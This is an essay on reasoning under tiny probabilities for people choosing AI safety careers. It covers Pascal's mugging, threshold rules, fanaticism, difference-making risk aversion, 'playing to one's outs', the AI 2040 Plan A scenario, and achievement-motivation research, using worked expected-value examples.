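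Not everyone accepts the comparison with voting. One commenter thought that voting has a point even when a single vote changes nothing, because democracy only works if most people take part. Another put the effect of a career in AI safety at about 50 microdooms or less and called that Pascalian, but didn't say the same of voting, because it takes so little effort. But the effort something takes doesn't change its odds of making a difference. A person can reasonably think that a 1-in-20,000 chance is too small to justify thirty years of work, and expected-value reasoning already allows for that by comparing the career with everything else they could do with the time.

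A philosopher who replied to the one-in-a-million argument proposed a different test, in which a small chance is not Pascalian if it is either well grounded in evidence or not ridiculously tiny. He called a probability Pascalian if somebody had more or less made it up and it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He argued that no probability is too small in itself, because voting stays worthwhile in larger and larger elections, where the chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks in proportion as the number of people affected grows. He would even accept a one-in-a-trillion chance that a tracking programme would avert extinction, if good astronomical data supported that figure.

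Most published estimates for careers in AI safety are large enough, but they are poorly grounded. The estimates of 16 microdooms, and of 49 for a smaller field, are well above one in a million. Hazem's corrected figure of 1.3 is just above it, while his original 0.038 was below. All of them start from guesses about the field as a whole. The careers still pass, because meeting either condition is enough, but if an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, the true figure may be below one in a million. The approach preferred in the original one-in-a-million argument is to lower poorly grounded estimates, much as Karnofsky does, and then take the result at face value. This seems better than a pass-or-fail test of grounding, because weak evidence still counts for a little.

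Kaczmarek argues in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* that the mugger's story fails because it is outlandish, which is different from being improbable. He imagines a warlord withholding medicine from millions of children. In return for some pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Snow there is extremely unlikely, but Kaczmarek would pay, and he thinks any minimally considerate person would. People could accept that it had snowed without revising their view of the world, but they would have to revise nearly all of it if a magic spell saved a quadrillion people in another dimension.

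His rule is that people may ignore an outcome if it is possible only under theories of the world they scarcely believe. Losing control of AI is not outlandish in this sense for the researcher, because she puts most of her confidence in theories under which it happens. Someone who finds those theories as hard to believe as magic could ignore it under the same rule. The rule explains why it is reasonable to walk away from the mugger, but it can't settle a dispute between people who start with different beliefs about AI.

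### Why thresholds fail when people share the work

Imagine that 10,000 people are deciding whether to join a project, that each would avert 0.9 microdooms, and that all of them ignore chances below one in a million. Each decides that her own chance is too small and doesn't join. Together they would have lowered the risk by 0.9 percentage points, saving an expected 72 million present lives. A minister who applied the same threshold to the whole project would have hired them all.

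The same thing happens within a single life. Sixteen microdooms over thirty years is about half a microdoom a year, so the career as a whole passes the test even though no single year does. People can also divide a danger into parts that each seem small enough to ignore. By one rough calculation, crossing a road in Britain without looking carries about an 8-in-a-million chance of serious injury. Someone who ignored chances below one in 100,000 would never look, and over sixty years of daily crossings her risk of serious injury would be about 16%.

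Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but that a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million people. Small chances matter too when people take them many times. He also held that an act with no noticeable effect of its own can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do serious harm.

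He did not conclude that each member of a group may claim an equal share of what it achieves. Suppose four people are about to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth is ready to replace any of them. If one of the four can save ten other people on her own, she should leave to do so, even though her equal share of the rescue would be 25 miners.

An obvious fix is to apply the threshold to a set of acts as a whole, but then somebody has to decide which acts to group together. A commenter on the coin story suggested a case where the grouping seems clear. If one payment to the stranger has one chance in N of turning hell into heaven, and N payments make it certain, it would be absurd to refuse every payment because each has only a small chance of working. He concluded that AI safety isn't a Pascal's mugging if many small efforts add up to a large change in the risk.

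That depends on the efforts adding up. Bostrom's mugger becomes no more credible when he has more victims. If 10,000 people hand him their wallets, the chance that they achieve anything is still one in 10 quadrillion, because if he is lying, they all achieve nothing. Votes and simulator sessions do add up, because each could matter in circumstances where the others don't. Research projects can add up too, unless they all depend on the same unlikely assumption.

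Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction between a whole project and a single contribution to it. He rejects every argument about existential risk that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous payoff, though critics often accuse people who share his worries of this Pascalian reasoning. If something has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, he argues, something else should have a larger chance of an equally large effect, and people should worry about that instead. He applies this to whole projects and lines of history. The next dollar or recruit is bound to raise a large project's chance of success only slightly, and he sees nothing Pascalian in that. He would call the reasoning Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and somebody used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of alternatives.

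This is a good rule as long as some route has a fair chance, but an extreme pessimist may think that none does. Speyer, in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, observes that if humanity's odds are as bad as the "Death With Dignity" post implies, appeals to a bright future become Pascalian too. The odds would have to be very bad for that to happen. On the logistic curve, a career that averts 11 microdooms when the chance of survival is 0.1% averts only 0.011 when it is one in a million. At 0.1%, the chances that the career and the whole route make a difference are still well above the risks that airlines guard against. At one in a million, the researcher's situation would be much closer to Pascal's mugging. Speyer doubts that clear thinking would lead to such a figure, because so much about the problem is still unknown.

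### The devil's tickets

A threshold is only one way to avoid acting on tiny chances, and the others have serious drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, begin with a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

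Every swap looked like a bargain, yet together they exchanged a certain year for almost certain death. Anyone who ranks such gambles has to accept one of these positions:

- **Recklessness:** however good a sure thing is, and however small a probability, some finite prize at that probability is better.
- **Timidity:** at some point, no prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
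- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about non-transitivity and concentrate on the other two. A timid person has to explain why larger prizes stop mattering. She might say that value has an upper limit, and that ten billion (10¹⁰) happy years already come extremely close to it. In that case she must prefer a coin flip that gives either 10¹⁰ happy years or an hour of misery to a coin flip that gives either 10⁸⁰ happy years or an hour and one second of misery. Her choices will also depend on things she can't affect. If countless happy lives in distant galaxies have already brought the value of the world near its limit, then on her view lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty hardly makes the world better.

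She could instead ignore small probabilities. The simplest such rule fails because any outcome is improbable when described in enough detail. Ten more years of life could go in billions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas construct a better rule, which ignores only the best and worst extremes of a gamble, except to break ties. Even under this rule, 10⁸⁰ good lives at a probability just below the threshold would be no better than a single good life at a probability just above it. With a threshold of 0.00001, she would still give up any sure good for a large enough prize at a probability of 0.000011, which looks hardly less reckless.

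Recklessness causes problems when expected values are infinite. A reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good, as in Pascal's original wager. The St Petersburg gamble raises a similar problem with only finite prizes. It pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Because every prize is finite, she would give up whatever she won for another play.

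Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, would rather accept these consequences than those of timidity. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. He admits that choosing the research is counterintuitive, but he distrusts intuitions about such numbers, citing evidence that jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false positive was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

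One of Wilkinson's arguments relies on a principle about scale, given in a *Summary* of his paper. If one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when we multiply all the payoffs in both by the same number. A person who rejects fanaticism, his word for roughly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, must either give up this principle or let absurdly small differences in probability decide her choices. He also argues that her rankings of options would depend on remote events, such as how life went in ancient Egypt, so she might need to consult an Egyptologist before choosing a charity. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, he has since defended this second argument against published objections.

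The researcher can choose a career without resolving the dilemma. Her 16 microdooms are worth 128,000 present lives, so her case doesn't depend on a payoff that grows without limit to make up for a vanishing probability. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold wouldn't necessarily rule out her work either. She thinks survival has a 10% chance, which is far above any plausible threshold, and her work would raise it to 10.0016%. She would dismiss that increase only if she applied the threshold to the difference she makes instead of to the chance of survival.

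### Wanting to make a difference oneself

Many people judge their options by the difference they themselves would make. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor, Evie, who is convinced that preventing extinction has the highest expected value. She knows that her $1,000 would almost certainly achieve next to nothing there, while a global health charity would very probably do some good with it. If she chooses the health charity for that reason, she shows difference-making risk aversion, a willingness to give up some expected good to be more certain of making a positive difference.

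Ordinary risk aversion, which concerns how the world turns out, would not have this effect on the researcher. If the only possible outcomes are survival and catastrophe, anyone who wants humanity to survive should prefer a 10.0016% chance of survival to a 10% chance, however risk-averse she is. When the alternative is another good cause, ordinary risk aversion can count for or against preventing catastrophes, as Greaves and colleagues acknowledge.

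They think difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to be better. In an example adapted from theirs, a coin flip determines which way a storm will go, and a rescuer can choose between two plans. The table shows how many villagers survive.

| | Heads | Tails | Lives the plan saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue | 10 | 0 | – |
| First plan | 20 | 10 | 10 for certain |
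| Second plan | 10 | 21 | 0 or 21 |

Either 10 or 20 people survive under the first plan, and either 10 or 21 under the second, with equal probability in each case. The second is better for the village. A rescuer who wants to be sure of saving somebody may still choose the first, because it saves 10 people whatever happens, while the second saves nobody if the coin lands heads. If she values her contribution by its square root, for instance, she will prefer the first plan as long as the second would save fewer than 40 people on tails.

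The preference can do more damage when several people share it. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does slight harm, or a risky one, which saves four lives or none. Their risky projects are linked so that exactly one of them will succeed. If both choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives between them. If both choose the safe one, they also save four, but they do the slight harm twice. Both would agree that this outcome is worse, but they bring it about because each wants to be sure that his own project saves someone.

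Something similar could happen in AI safety. Suppose two approaches to alignment look equally promising, but only one will turn out to matter. A researcher who specialises averts 40 microdooms if she picks the right approach and none if she doesn't, while one who divides her time averts 18 either way. Two specialists, one on each approach, avert 40 between them, and two generalists avert 36. But if both researchers dread a 50% chance of having wasted their careers, they will become generalists.

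People can dislike unknown odds as well as long ones, with much the same result. In another example from the paper, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Two people each choose an urn, and one bets on black and the other on red. A winning bet saves ten lives with the first urn and slightly more with the second. If both choose the second urn, exactly one of them wins, and they save the larger number. If both insist on known odds, they save only ten. A preference for well-grounded probabilities can therefore mean that fewer people are saved, if it goes beyond correcting unreliable estimates.

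Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* separates these two attitudes from a third, the wish to avoid the worst states of the world. It defines difference-making risk aversion as a dislike of doing no tangible good or causing harm. This aversion counts against small AI safety projects on both grounds. Under the default settings mentioned earlier, which come from another Rethink Priorities model, such a project has only a 2.5% chance of a good effect and a 1.1% chance of a bad one. If a good effect counts as 1 and a bad one as −1, the expected value is about +0.014.

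To see how a risk-averse person might judge the project, take the model of risk aversion developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. She starts with the worst result, −1, and adds each improvement on it multiplied by a weight. For a risk-neutral person, the weight is the chance of doing at least that well. For a risk-averse person it is smaller, for example the square of that chance. The project has a 98.92% chance of doing no harm and a 2.52% chance of doing good, so its value to her is

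−1 + 0.9892² + 0.0252² ≈ −0.021.

She would refuse the project even if she had to give up nothing for it, although it does good on average. Her refusal depends on both the small chance of making a difference and the chance of harm. If the project could do no harm, she would give it a small positive value, far below its expected value.

*Better difference-making views* proposes some repairs, one of which is to sort the possible outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. In the storm example, the sorted outcomes are 0 and 10 survivors without a rescue, 10 and 20 with the first plan, and 10 and 21 with the second. The first plan improves on no rescue by 10 in both cases, and the second by 10 and 11, so the rescuer chooses the second. This removes the conflict but also much of the preference's appeal, because the sorted figures no longer show whether she herself saved anyone.

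Greaves and colleagues suggest that people may really want a meaningful life. Thirty years of research that changed nothing can feel like a wasted sacrifice, whereas someone who has saved hundreds of children from malaria has done something significant. But if a person finds meaning in helping others, they argue, it is odd for her to find more meaning in a choice that helps them less. That seems right for a donor choosing between charities, but a researcher is also deciding how to spend her own life, and she may want some visible success for herself, just as she wants time with her children. She can count the lack of it as a personal drawback of the career without claiming that a safer project would be better for the world.

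She could also care about the difference a group makes. On the logarithmic model, the 1,100 people in the field lower the risk by 12 percentage points, so their joint work has roughly a one-in-eight chance of deciding the outcome. Greaves and colleagues note that people who are risk-averse about what they achieve together avoid Rio and Renzo's mistake, at least within their own group. But they see no obvious reason to count only one group's efforts rather than everybody's, and a person who counts everybody's is close to caring simply about how the world turns out.

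## Should people who expect to fail plan for the cases in which they could succeed?

Suppose the researcher finds an approach that would help a lot if alignment turned out to be easy in one particular respect. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it will. When her colleagues explain why they doubt it, she answers that if they are right, everyone will die whatever she does, so she may as well assume they are wrong.

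People who expect to fail have some reason to plan for the cases in which they could succeed, because cases in which two actions lead to the same result don't affect which action is better. A doctor may think a patient is 90% likely to have an untreatable disease and 10% likely to have a treatable one with the same symptoms. She can sensibly prescribe the treatment without expecting a recovery, because her prescription matters only if the disease is treatable.

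But this works only if the treatment is harmless when the disease is untreatable. If it would make the patient's last months miserable, the doctor has to weigh that too, and the disease is nine times as likely to be untreatable as treatable.

### What the hopeful assumption leaves out

Suppose the researcher's bold approach raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points if her assumption holds. If it doesn't, the approach lowers the chance by 1 point, perhaps because it uses up money and public trust that other people's work needs. She could instead do something dull, such as making existing tests of AI systems more reliable, which raises the chance by 0.2 points either way.

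| | Assumption holds (10%) | Assumption fails (90%) | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold approach | +5 points | −1 point | −0.4 points |
| Dull approach | +0.2 points | +0.2 points | +0.2 points |

If she assumes the hopeful case, she compares 5 points with 0.2 and picks the bold approach, which on average makes catastrophe more likely. She should pick it only if the assumption has more than a 20% chance of being true, or if the bold approach adds less than a third of a point of risk when the assumption is false.

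She tells her colleagues that everyone will die anyway if the assumption fails. This answer would be sound if survival were impossible in that case, because the bold approach would then have nothing to damage. But she puts survival at 10% overall, which could mean a 28% chance if the assumption holds and an 8% chance if it fails. Since the assumption is nine times as likely to fail as to hold, 7.2 of her 10 percentage points would come from the case in which she treats the chance of survival as zero.

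Someone who thinks the chance of survival in the gloomy case is only 0.1% can lose at most 0.1 percentage points there. Extreme pessimists therefore have the strongest reason to gamble, but they also do the most damage if they are wrong.

She should still allow for the chance that her gloomy view is wrong. When she was unsure where humanity was on the success curve, most of her expected gain came from the hopeful model, but she kept both models in the calculation.

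### Yudkowsky's objections

In the "Death With Dignity" post, Yudkowsky imagines a reader who has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to act as if it will work. One of his objections is that people who reason like this don't stop at one assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they decide that they are doomed if it is true, and so assume it is false. If three independent assumptions each have a 20% chance of being true, there is only a 0.8% chance that all three are. A scheme that adds 5 points only if all three are true is worth 0.04 points on average, a fifth as much as the dull approach, even if it never does any harm.

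Yudkowsky says that if the argument worked at all, a person could use it only once, and that people who use it rarely keep count. This limit is best read as a rule of thumb, because two independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have an 81% chance of both being true, which is far better than the chance of a single assumption that is 20% likely.

He also thinks people overrate their schemes. He writes that in an unfamiliar and complicated field, a scheme that looks certain to work, even to him, may have a 50% chance, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has none. He offers no data for these figures, and "none" can't be literally right. But it is plausible that people overrate their schemes, because someone who picks the most promising of many has probably overestimated it.

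In the objection he calls most fundamental, he doubts that humanity, if it survived, would do so because somebody bet on a particular miracle and got it. He thinks it more likely that something would go unexpectedly well, and that people who had kept working on the problem as it really looked would be able to take advantage of it.

Suppose the researcher's favourite miracle has a 1% chance of happening, and there is a 4% chance of some other lucky opening that she can't describe in advance. Preparing only for her miracle adds 10 points if it happens, or 0.1 points on average. More general preparation adds 4 points whichever opening appears, or 0.2 points on average. The specialised work would be better if her miracle accounted for more than two percentage points of the combined 5% chance, so the objection depends on how well people can predict where good luck will come from.

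Assumptions that seem unlikely sometimes turn out to be true. According to *Have we already lost?* (2026), many people in 2024 distrusted strategies that relied on Anthropic having some of the best AI models, since it had much less computing power than its rivals. By 2026 its models were competitive with OpenAI's. People who had relied on that assumption were right, but this doesn't show whether Anthropic's success has made a catastrophe less likely. MIRI's experience after the release of ChatGPT fits Yudkowsky's picture better, because public interest gave an existing organisation a chance to do a different kind of work.

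### The case against desperate gambles

Yudkowsky adds that schemes of this kind usually do harm. Their inventors answer every criticism by saying that otherwise everyone is doomed, so they have no reason to fix the faults their critics find. The schemes also take money and talent away from work that could help in the situation everyone expects.

Yudkowsky applies this to dishonesty as well. His imagined reader suggests exaggerating how much hope there is, so that the public stays calm and supporters stay generous. Yudkowsky replies that if good people lie, nobody can rely on what they say, and they won't be able to cooperate when a real opportunity appears. He also thinks that pessimists have less reason than other people to break a moral rule, because they don't expect doing so to save anyone.

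This is a good reply to the worry that pessimism makes people dangerous, as long as the pessimist distrusts extreme schemes at least as much as ordinary work. Someone who thinks ordinary work is hopeless and a crime has a 1% chance of succeeding could instead conclude that the crime is worth attempting. They would be overlooking the harm in the other 99% of cases, including the damage to everyone else working on the problem.

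### Playing to one's outs

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, agreed with most of this but disliked the talk of dying. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he borrowed a different phrase from Magic: The Gathering, a game in which players draw cards from shuffled decks. If a player is far enough behind, limiting the damage each turn only delays her defeat. She should look for her outs, the draws that could still win her the game, and plan for one to happen. An out may be a card she draws or one her opponent fails to draw.

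Suppose a card player will lose next turn unless she draws one of two winning cards from the 40 left in her deck. Her chance is 5%. If a move would let her use those cards, she should make it even if it leaves her defenceless, because she will lose anyway if she doesn't draw one. She can ignore the other 95% of cases because a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one and she knows what is in her deck.

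Ladish separates convenient assumptions from things that have to go right for humanity to avoid extinction. He thinks any workable plan will probably need several such things, and that a person can reasonably work on one of them while doubting that the rest will go right. If the others have a 5% chance of all going right, and someone's work raises the chance of this one from 20% to 30%, they add half a percentage point to the chance of survival. If the others fail, they have lost only their own time. But humanity could survive without a convenient assumption coming true, so work that relies on one can get in the way of other routes to survival.

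Several commenters objected that, outside a game, people don't know their outs. One warned that an apparent out may not be real, that people may be able to think of only a small share of their outs, and that someone pursuing the ones she knows about may ruin others without noticing. Another said that the next few turns might go less badly than expected, which is also an out. Ordinary good play preserves that chance, but a player who drops her defences in the hope of a rare card loses it. He concluded that people should first learn more about the state of the game. A third compared the situation to programming, where someone who can't find the bugs should tidy up the code.

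Another problem is that in a game any win is better than any loss. In life, a drastic step that causes a lot of suffering may be justified if it adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, which is worth 160 million expected present lives, but may not be if it adds 0.02 points, which is worth 1.6 million. Someone who thinks only about winning would take the step in either case, if it were the best available way to win.

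Ladish replied that outs are very hard to find, but that in most futures where humanity wins, some people will have found them and played to them. He admitted that he didn't know of any. He was working on things he thought outs might require, and hoping somebody would find one.

Ladish also thought that a shortage of people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. A commenter was less sure, because it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. If a dangerous plan does 20 times as much harm as a good plan does good, a slogan that inspires 20 good plans for every dangerous one does no net good. Ladish answered that people drawn to rash plans tend to carry them out badly, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995. This is only slightly reassuring, since that attack killed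 more than a dozen people.

In practice, Ladish and his critics are closer than their slogans suggest. Someone who knows of no outs and works on what an out would probably require is doing much the same thing as the programmer who tidies up the code. Ladish thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and that they differed only in attitude. But the slogan doesn't help someone decide whether a particular hopeful plan is worth pursuing.

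### A test for hopeful plans

The objections suggest four steps for judging such a plan:

1. List everything that has to be true for it to work.
2. Multiply the probabilities, estimating each one on the supposition that the earlier ones hold.
3. Estimate what the plan would do if one of them failed, including any harm to other people's work.
4. Ask whether the work would still be useful if humanity survived by some other route.

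If P is the probability that all the assumptions hold, g is the gain when they do, and e is the average effect when at least one fails, the expected effect is

Pg + (1 − P)e.

Steps 3 and 4 are both ways of estimating e, which people tend to leave out. When P is 10%, a one-point change in e matters nine times as much as a one-point change in g.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, a post from 2026, carries out the first step for Google's April 2025 safety plan. It lists eight conditions the plan depends on and says there are many more. For example, AI must improve without unexpectedly large jumps, Google's tests must reveal dangerous abilities, and an AI system capable of solving alignment must not itself be a threat. If each of the eight conditions has a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that they all hold is 43%. At 80% each, it is 17%.

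The post recommends plans that include alternatives. Suppose there are three approaches, any one of which is enough, and each depends on a different assumption with a 20% chance of being true. If the assumptions are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one is true, compared with a 0.8% chance that all three are. Real approaches tend to share weaknesses, so 49% is probably too high, but adding an alternative usually helps more than slightly improving the reliability of a plan that needs many assumptions to be true.

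A plan can also have value even if its main assumption is very unlikely to be true. *FAQ*, an August 2026 post, argues for research that would let parents choose or edit their future children's genes. Its author hopes that some of those children will be intelligent enough to find a way to prevent an AI catastrophe, and presents the research as one way people could still succeed. He or she concedes that the research will be almost useless if artificial general intelligence arrives within 15 years.

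The author considers a case in which artificial general intelligence has a 10% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it has not arrived is then 1.5% after 40 years (0.9⁴⁰) and 0.5% after 50. Rescuing the world in year 40 instead of year 50 would therefore reduce the risk by about 1 percentage point, or by about 5 points if the yearly chance were 5%.

This is better than assuming that there is plenty of time, but the calculation covers only one item on the list. It also assumes that the rescue is certain once the children have grown up, and that it comes ten years sooner, which is a very large acceleration. If the chance of a rescue is 10%, and a project brings it forward by one year, from year 41 to year 40, the benefit at the 10% rate falls from about 1 percentage point to 0.015 percentage points. One commenter also warned that combining many genetic changes could have side effects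 that take decades to measure, and that earlier attempts to improve heredity had gone badly wrong. The author replied that parents rather than governments would make the choices, and proposed rules to protect their freedom. Those safeguards might work, but the children would still face the risk if artificial general intelligence arrived too early for the plan to succeed.

### Is it worth preparing for a deal that may never come?

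*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to slow down AI development, take joint control of the supply of new chips and allow audits of data centres. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation and not a prediction, and *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list.

One commenter defended this sort of planning in Ladish's terms. Political support for strong restrictions is too weak at present, he argued, so people should put most of their energy into preparing for unlikely futures in which they get lucky, "i.e., playing to our outs". One such stroke of luck would be a sudden surge of political will, and somebody would then need to have a plan ready. (He didn't think Plan A was good enough to be that plan.)

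The plan depends on many assumptions. Both governments have to want a deal, and there have to be terms that both would accept. Some critics in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* expect America to insist on staying ahead and China to refuse to stay behind, which may make such terms impossible. The deal has to last, without anyone building a dangerous system in secret. Alignment has to be hard enough that humanity needs the plan, yet easy enough to solve before the deal falls apart. *Foundational beliefs* (2026) makes the more general criticism that AI safety strategies often depend on an idealised government rather than the existing one.

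A story makes such a list harder to write. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the scenario, objected that readers can't easily tell which events are goals and which are included for realism. The team has published a supplement that tries to separate them.

Two of the probabilities come from a member of the team. He gives about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040, and about a 10% chance that a secret project would by then have built AI better than top human experts without anyone noticing. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is about 45%.

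The other numbers here are only for illustration. Suppose there is a 10% chance that enough political will appears. Suppose too that, if it does, having a detailed plan ready raises the chance of a deal from 40% to 50%, and that a deal that escapes both dangers raises the chance of survival from 10% to 50%. Preparing the plan then adds

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.45 × 40 = 0.18 percentage points

to the chance of survival. That is the combined effect of everybody who works on such plans.

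A failed deal could leave the world worse off, for instance if it ended with large stocks of chips ready for a new race. But even if every failed deal destroyed the remaining 10% chance of survival, the expected loss would be only 0.055 points, because the plan would bring about so few deals. The work's effects matter more in the 90% of cases where the political will never appears. An average loss of 0.2 points in those cases would cancel the whole gain. That could happen if the plan made AI safety look partisan, or took up the time of people who would otherwise do something more useful.

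*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* points to the Covid pandemic when discussing how likely the necessary political will is. During the pandemic, governments adopted lockdowns and huge cash payments that almost nobody would have thought possible in January 2020. One example can't justify any particular probability, but it shows that political limits can change faster than people can write a good plan, which is a reason to write one early.

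The plan does fairly well on the last step of the test. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* concedes that it will "obviously never happen exactly" as written, and defends making such plans more than this particular plan. In a reply to *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the scenario's authors argues that even the plan's loosely structured core would be a significant improvement. The team also takes seriously a full shutdown of AI development, which it calls Plan S and thinks might be better. Methods for locating chips and inspecting data centres would help with either a shutdown or a slowdown.

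Plans that rely on government cooperation would probably be less useful if governments did very little. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) orders strategies by the political will they need. Plan A allows ten years for safety work under strong international cooperation. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and Plan C relies on a leading company's head start of two to nine months. A company with a few months to spare needs safety methods it can apply quickly, which an inspection treaty would not provide.

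One part of the AI Futures Project's plan would get in the way of another route to success. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders can check their work, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The commenter who wrote about outs would instead restrict advanced knowledge to people with security clearance, because he fears that researchers will publish a method for running superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another commenter asked how a deal could survive if both governments knew such a method and could use it in secret.

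If the researcher is unsure who is right, she should hesitate to work on rules about publication, because rules that help under one view do harm under the other. Both sides want limits on the world's largest data centres, so she could instead work on ways to inspect these centres.

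## Does expecting to fail make people try less?

Suppose the researcher would avert 16 microdooms by working steadily for thirty years. If pessimism makes her quit after ten, she may avert only a third as many.

The common-sense view is that people try harder when they think they will succeed. In expectancy-value theories, this becomes a formula in which a person's motivation to do something equals her estimated chance of success multiplied by how much she values success. If that estimate falls from 10% to 1% and the value stays the same, her motivation should fall to a tenth of what it was.

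In the formula, motivation depends on the chance of success, whereas the expected value of effort depends on how much the effort changes that chance. A student who is sure to pass an exam without revising expects to succeed but gains nothing by revising. The difference rarely shows in a laboratory, because nobody solves a puzzle without attempting it. It matters for the researcher because humanity could survive without her help.

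### Atkinson's model

Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, proposed that the strength of a person's motivation is the product of her motive, her expectancy and the incentive. The motive is a lasting trait, roughly how much satisfaction she gets from achieving things. The expectancy is the probability P that she gives to success. For the incentive, the attraction of this particular success, he assumed a value of 1 − P, because people take more pride in doing something hard. If M is the strength of her motive, her motivation is

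M × P × (1 − P).

With M set at 1, this comes to 0.09 when the chance of success is 10%, 0.25 when it is 50%, and 0.09 when it is 90%. Even odds attract her most because she would take little pride in succeeding at an easy task and would probably fail at a very hard one.

Atkinson's product, P(1 − P), measures how much a person wants to do the work. The slope of the logistic success curve is also P(1 − P), but for an unrelated reason. If both formulas were right, a person with a 1% chance of success would achieve far less by working than she would at 50%, and would also feel only about a twenty-fifth of the desire to do the work.

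Atkinson treated the fear of failure in the same way. Failing at an easy task is more embarrassing, so he gave failure an incentive of −P. Its probability is 1 − P, and if F is the strength of a person's motive to avoid failure, her total motivation is

(M − F) × P × (1 − P).

When F is larger than M, she wants to avoid every task, especially those with even odds. If she has to choose one, she should pick a task so easy that she can't fail or so hard that nobody would blame her for failing. But if she can't choose the task, Atkinson expected her to try hardest at even odds, like everyone else, because succeeding is then her only way to avoid failing.

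He tested this by offering female students a small cash prize for doing well at two 20-minute tasks. He varied their chances by telling them how many people they were competing against and how many prizes there were. Students with a strong achievement motive did better at middling odds than at very good or very bad ones, and so did students with a weak motive, whom he presumed to be more fearful. In later experiments, people played a ring-toss game and chose how hard to make it. According to teaching slides from the Personality Project, their preferences also rose and then fell as the odds improved, but the peak was not at 50%, so the general shape of Atkinson's curve has held up better than his exact formula.

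### Who gives up?

The psychologist Norman Feather studied how long people persist at a task when they keep failing. He described the task as easy, with a 70% chance of success, or as very difficult, with a 5% chance. Personality Project's *Achievement Motivation and Test Anxiety* gives the number who persisted:

| | Persisted at the "easy" task | Persisted at the "difficult" task |
|---|---|---|
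| Strong achievement motive | 6 of 8 | 2 of 9 |
| Weak achievement motive | 3 of 9 | 6 of 8 |

Atkinson's model can explain this pattern. Someone who fails at a task with a supposed 70% chance of success will lower her estimate towards 50%, which attracts eager people and repels fearful ones. If the supposed chance was 5%, failing moves her estimate even further from 50%. Eager people then lose interest, while fearful people carry on because failing at such a hard task is little cause for shame.

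Overall, 9 of 17 people persisted at the task they thought easy, and 8 of 17 persisted at the one they thought nearly hopeless. An experiment on 34 people can't settle much, but it is a reason to doubt that long odds discourage everybody.

It also suggests that pessimism may affect which work people choose as well as how much they do. A researcher who dreads failure may be comfortable with a problem that nobody expects her to solve, because nobody could blame her for failing. She might choose a very ambitious project for that reason, or a safe one that she knows she can publish, with little regard for what would lower the risk.

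### What does she expect to succeed at?

Atkinson's incentive represents pride in an achievement, and pride is unlikely to be the researcher's only motive. Humanity's survival does not become less valuable to her as it becomes more likely. A later version of the formula, which the Personality Project also gives, adds a separate term for motives other than achievement. For her, these could include a salary, the company of her colleagues, and wanting her children to live. If they are strong enough, she may work nearly as hard with a 1% chance of success as with a 50% chance.

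The theory also doesn't specify which success she has in mind while she works. If it is humanity's survival, which she gives a 10% chance, P(1 − P) is 0.09. If it is her own career deciding the outcome, which she originally guessed had a one in a thousand chance, the value is about 0.001. If it is this month's experiment working, and she gives that a 60% chance, the value is 0.24.

The psychologist Joel Raynor extended the model to careers, in which each step depends on the one before. The Personality Project's slides follow a first-year psychology student who has a 90% chance of getting through each of twelve stages, from her introductory course to a full professorship. Her chance of getting through all of them is about 28%. On Raynor's account, her motivation for the first course includes the pull of every later stage that depends on it. The twelve values of P(1 − P) add up to about 2.5,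 almost thirty times the 0.09 for the course alone. (If she fears failure more than she wants success, the total is just as large but negative, and a long career ahead makes the first course more frightening.)

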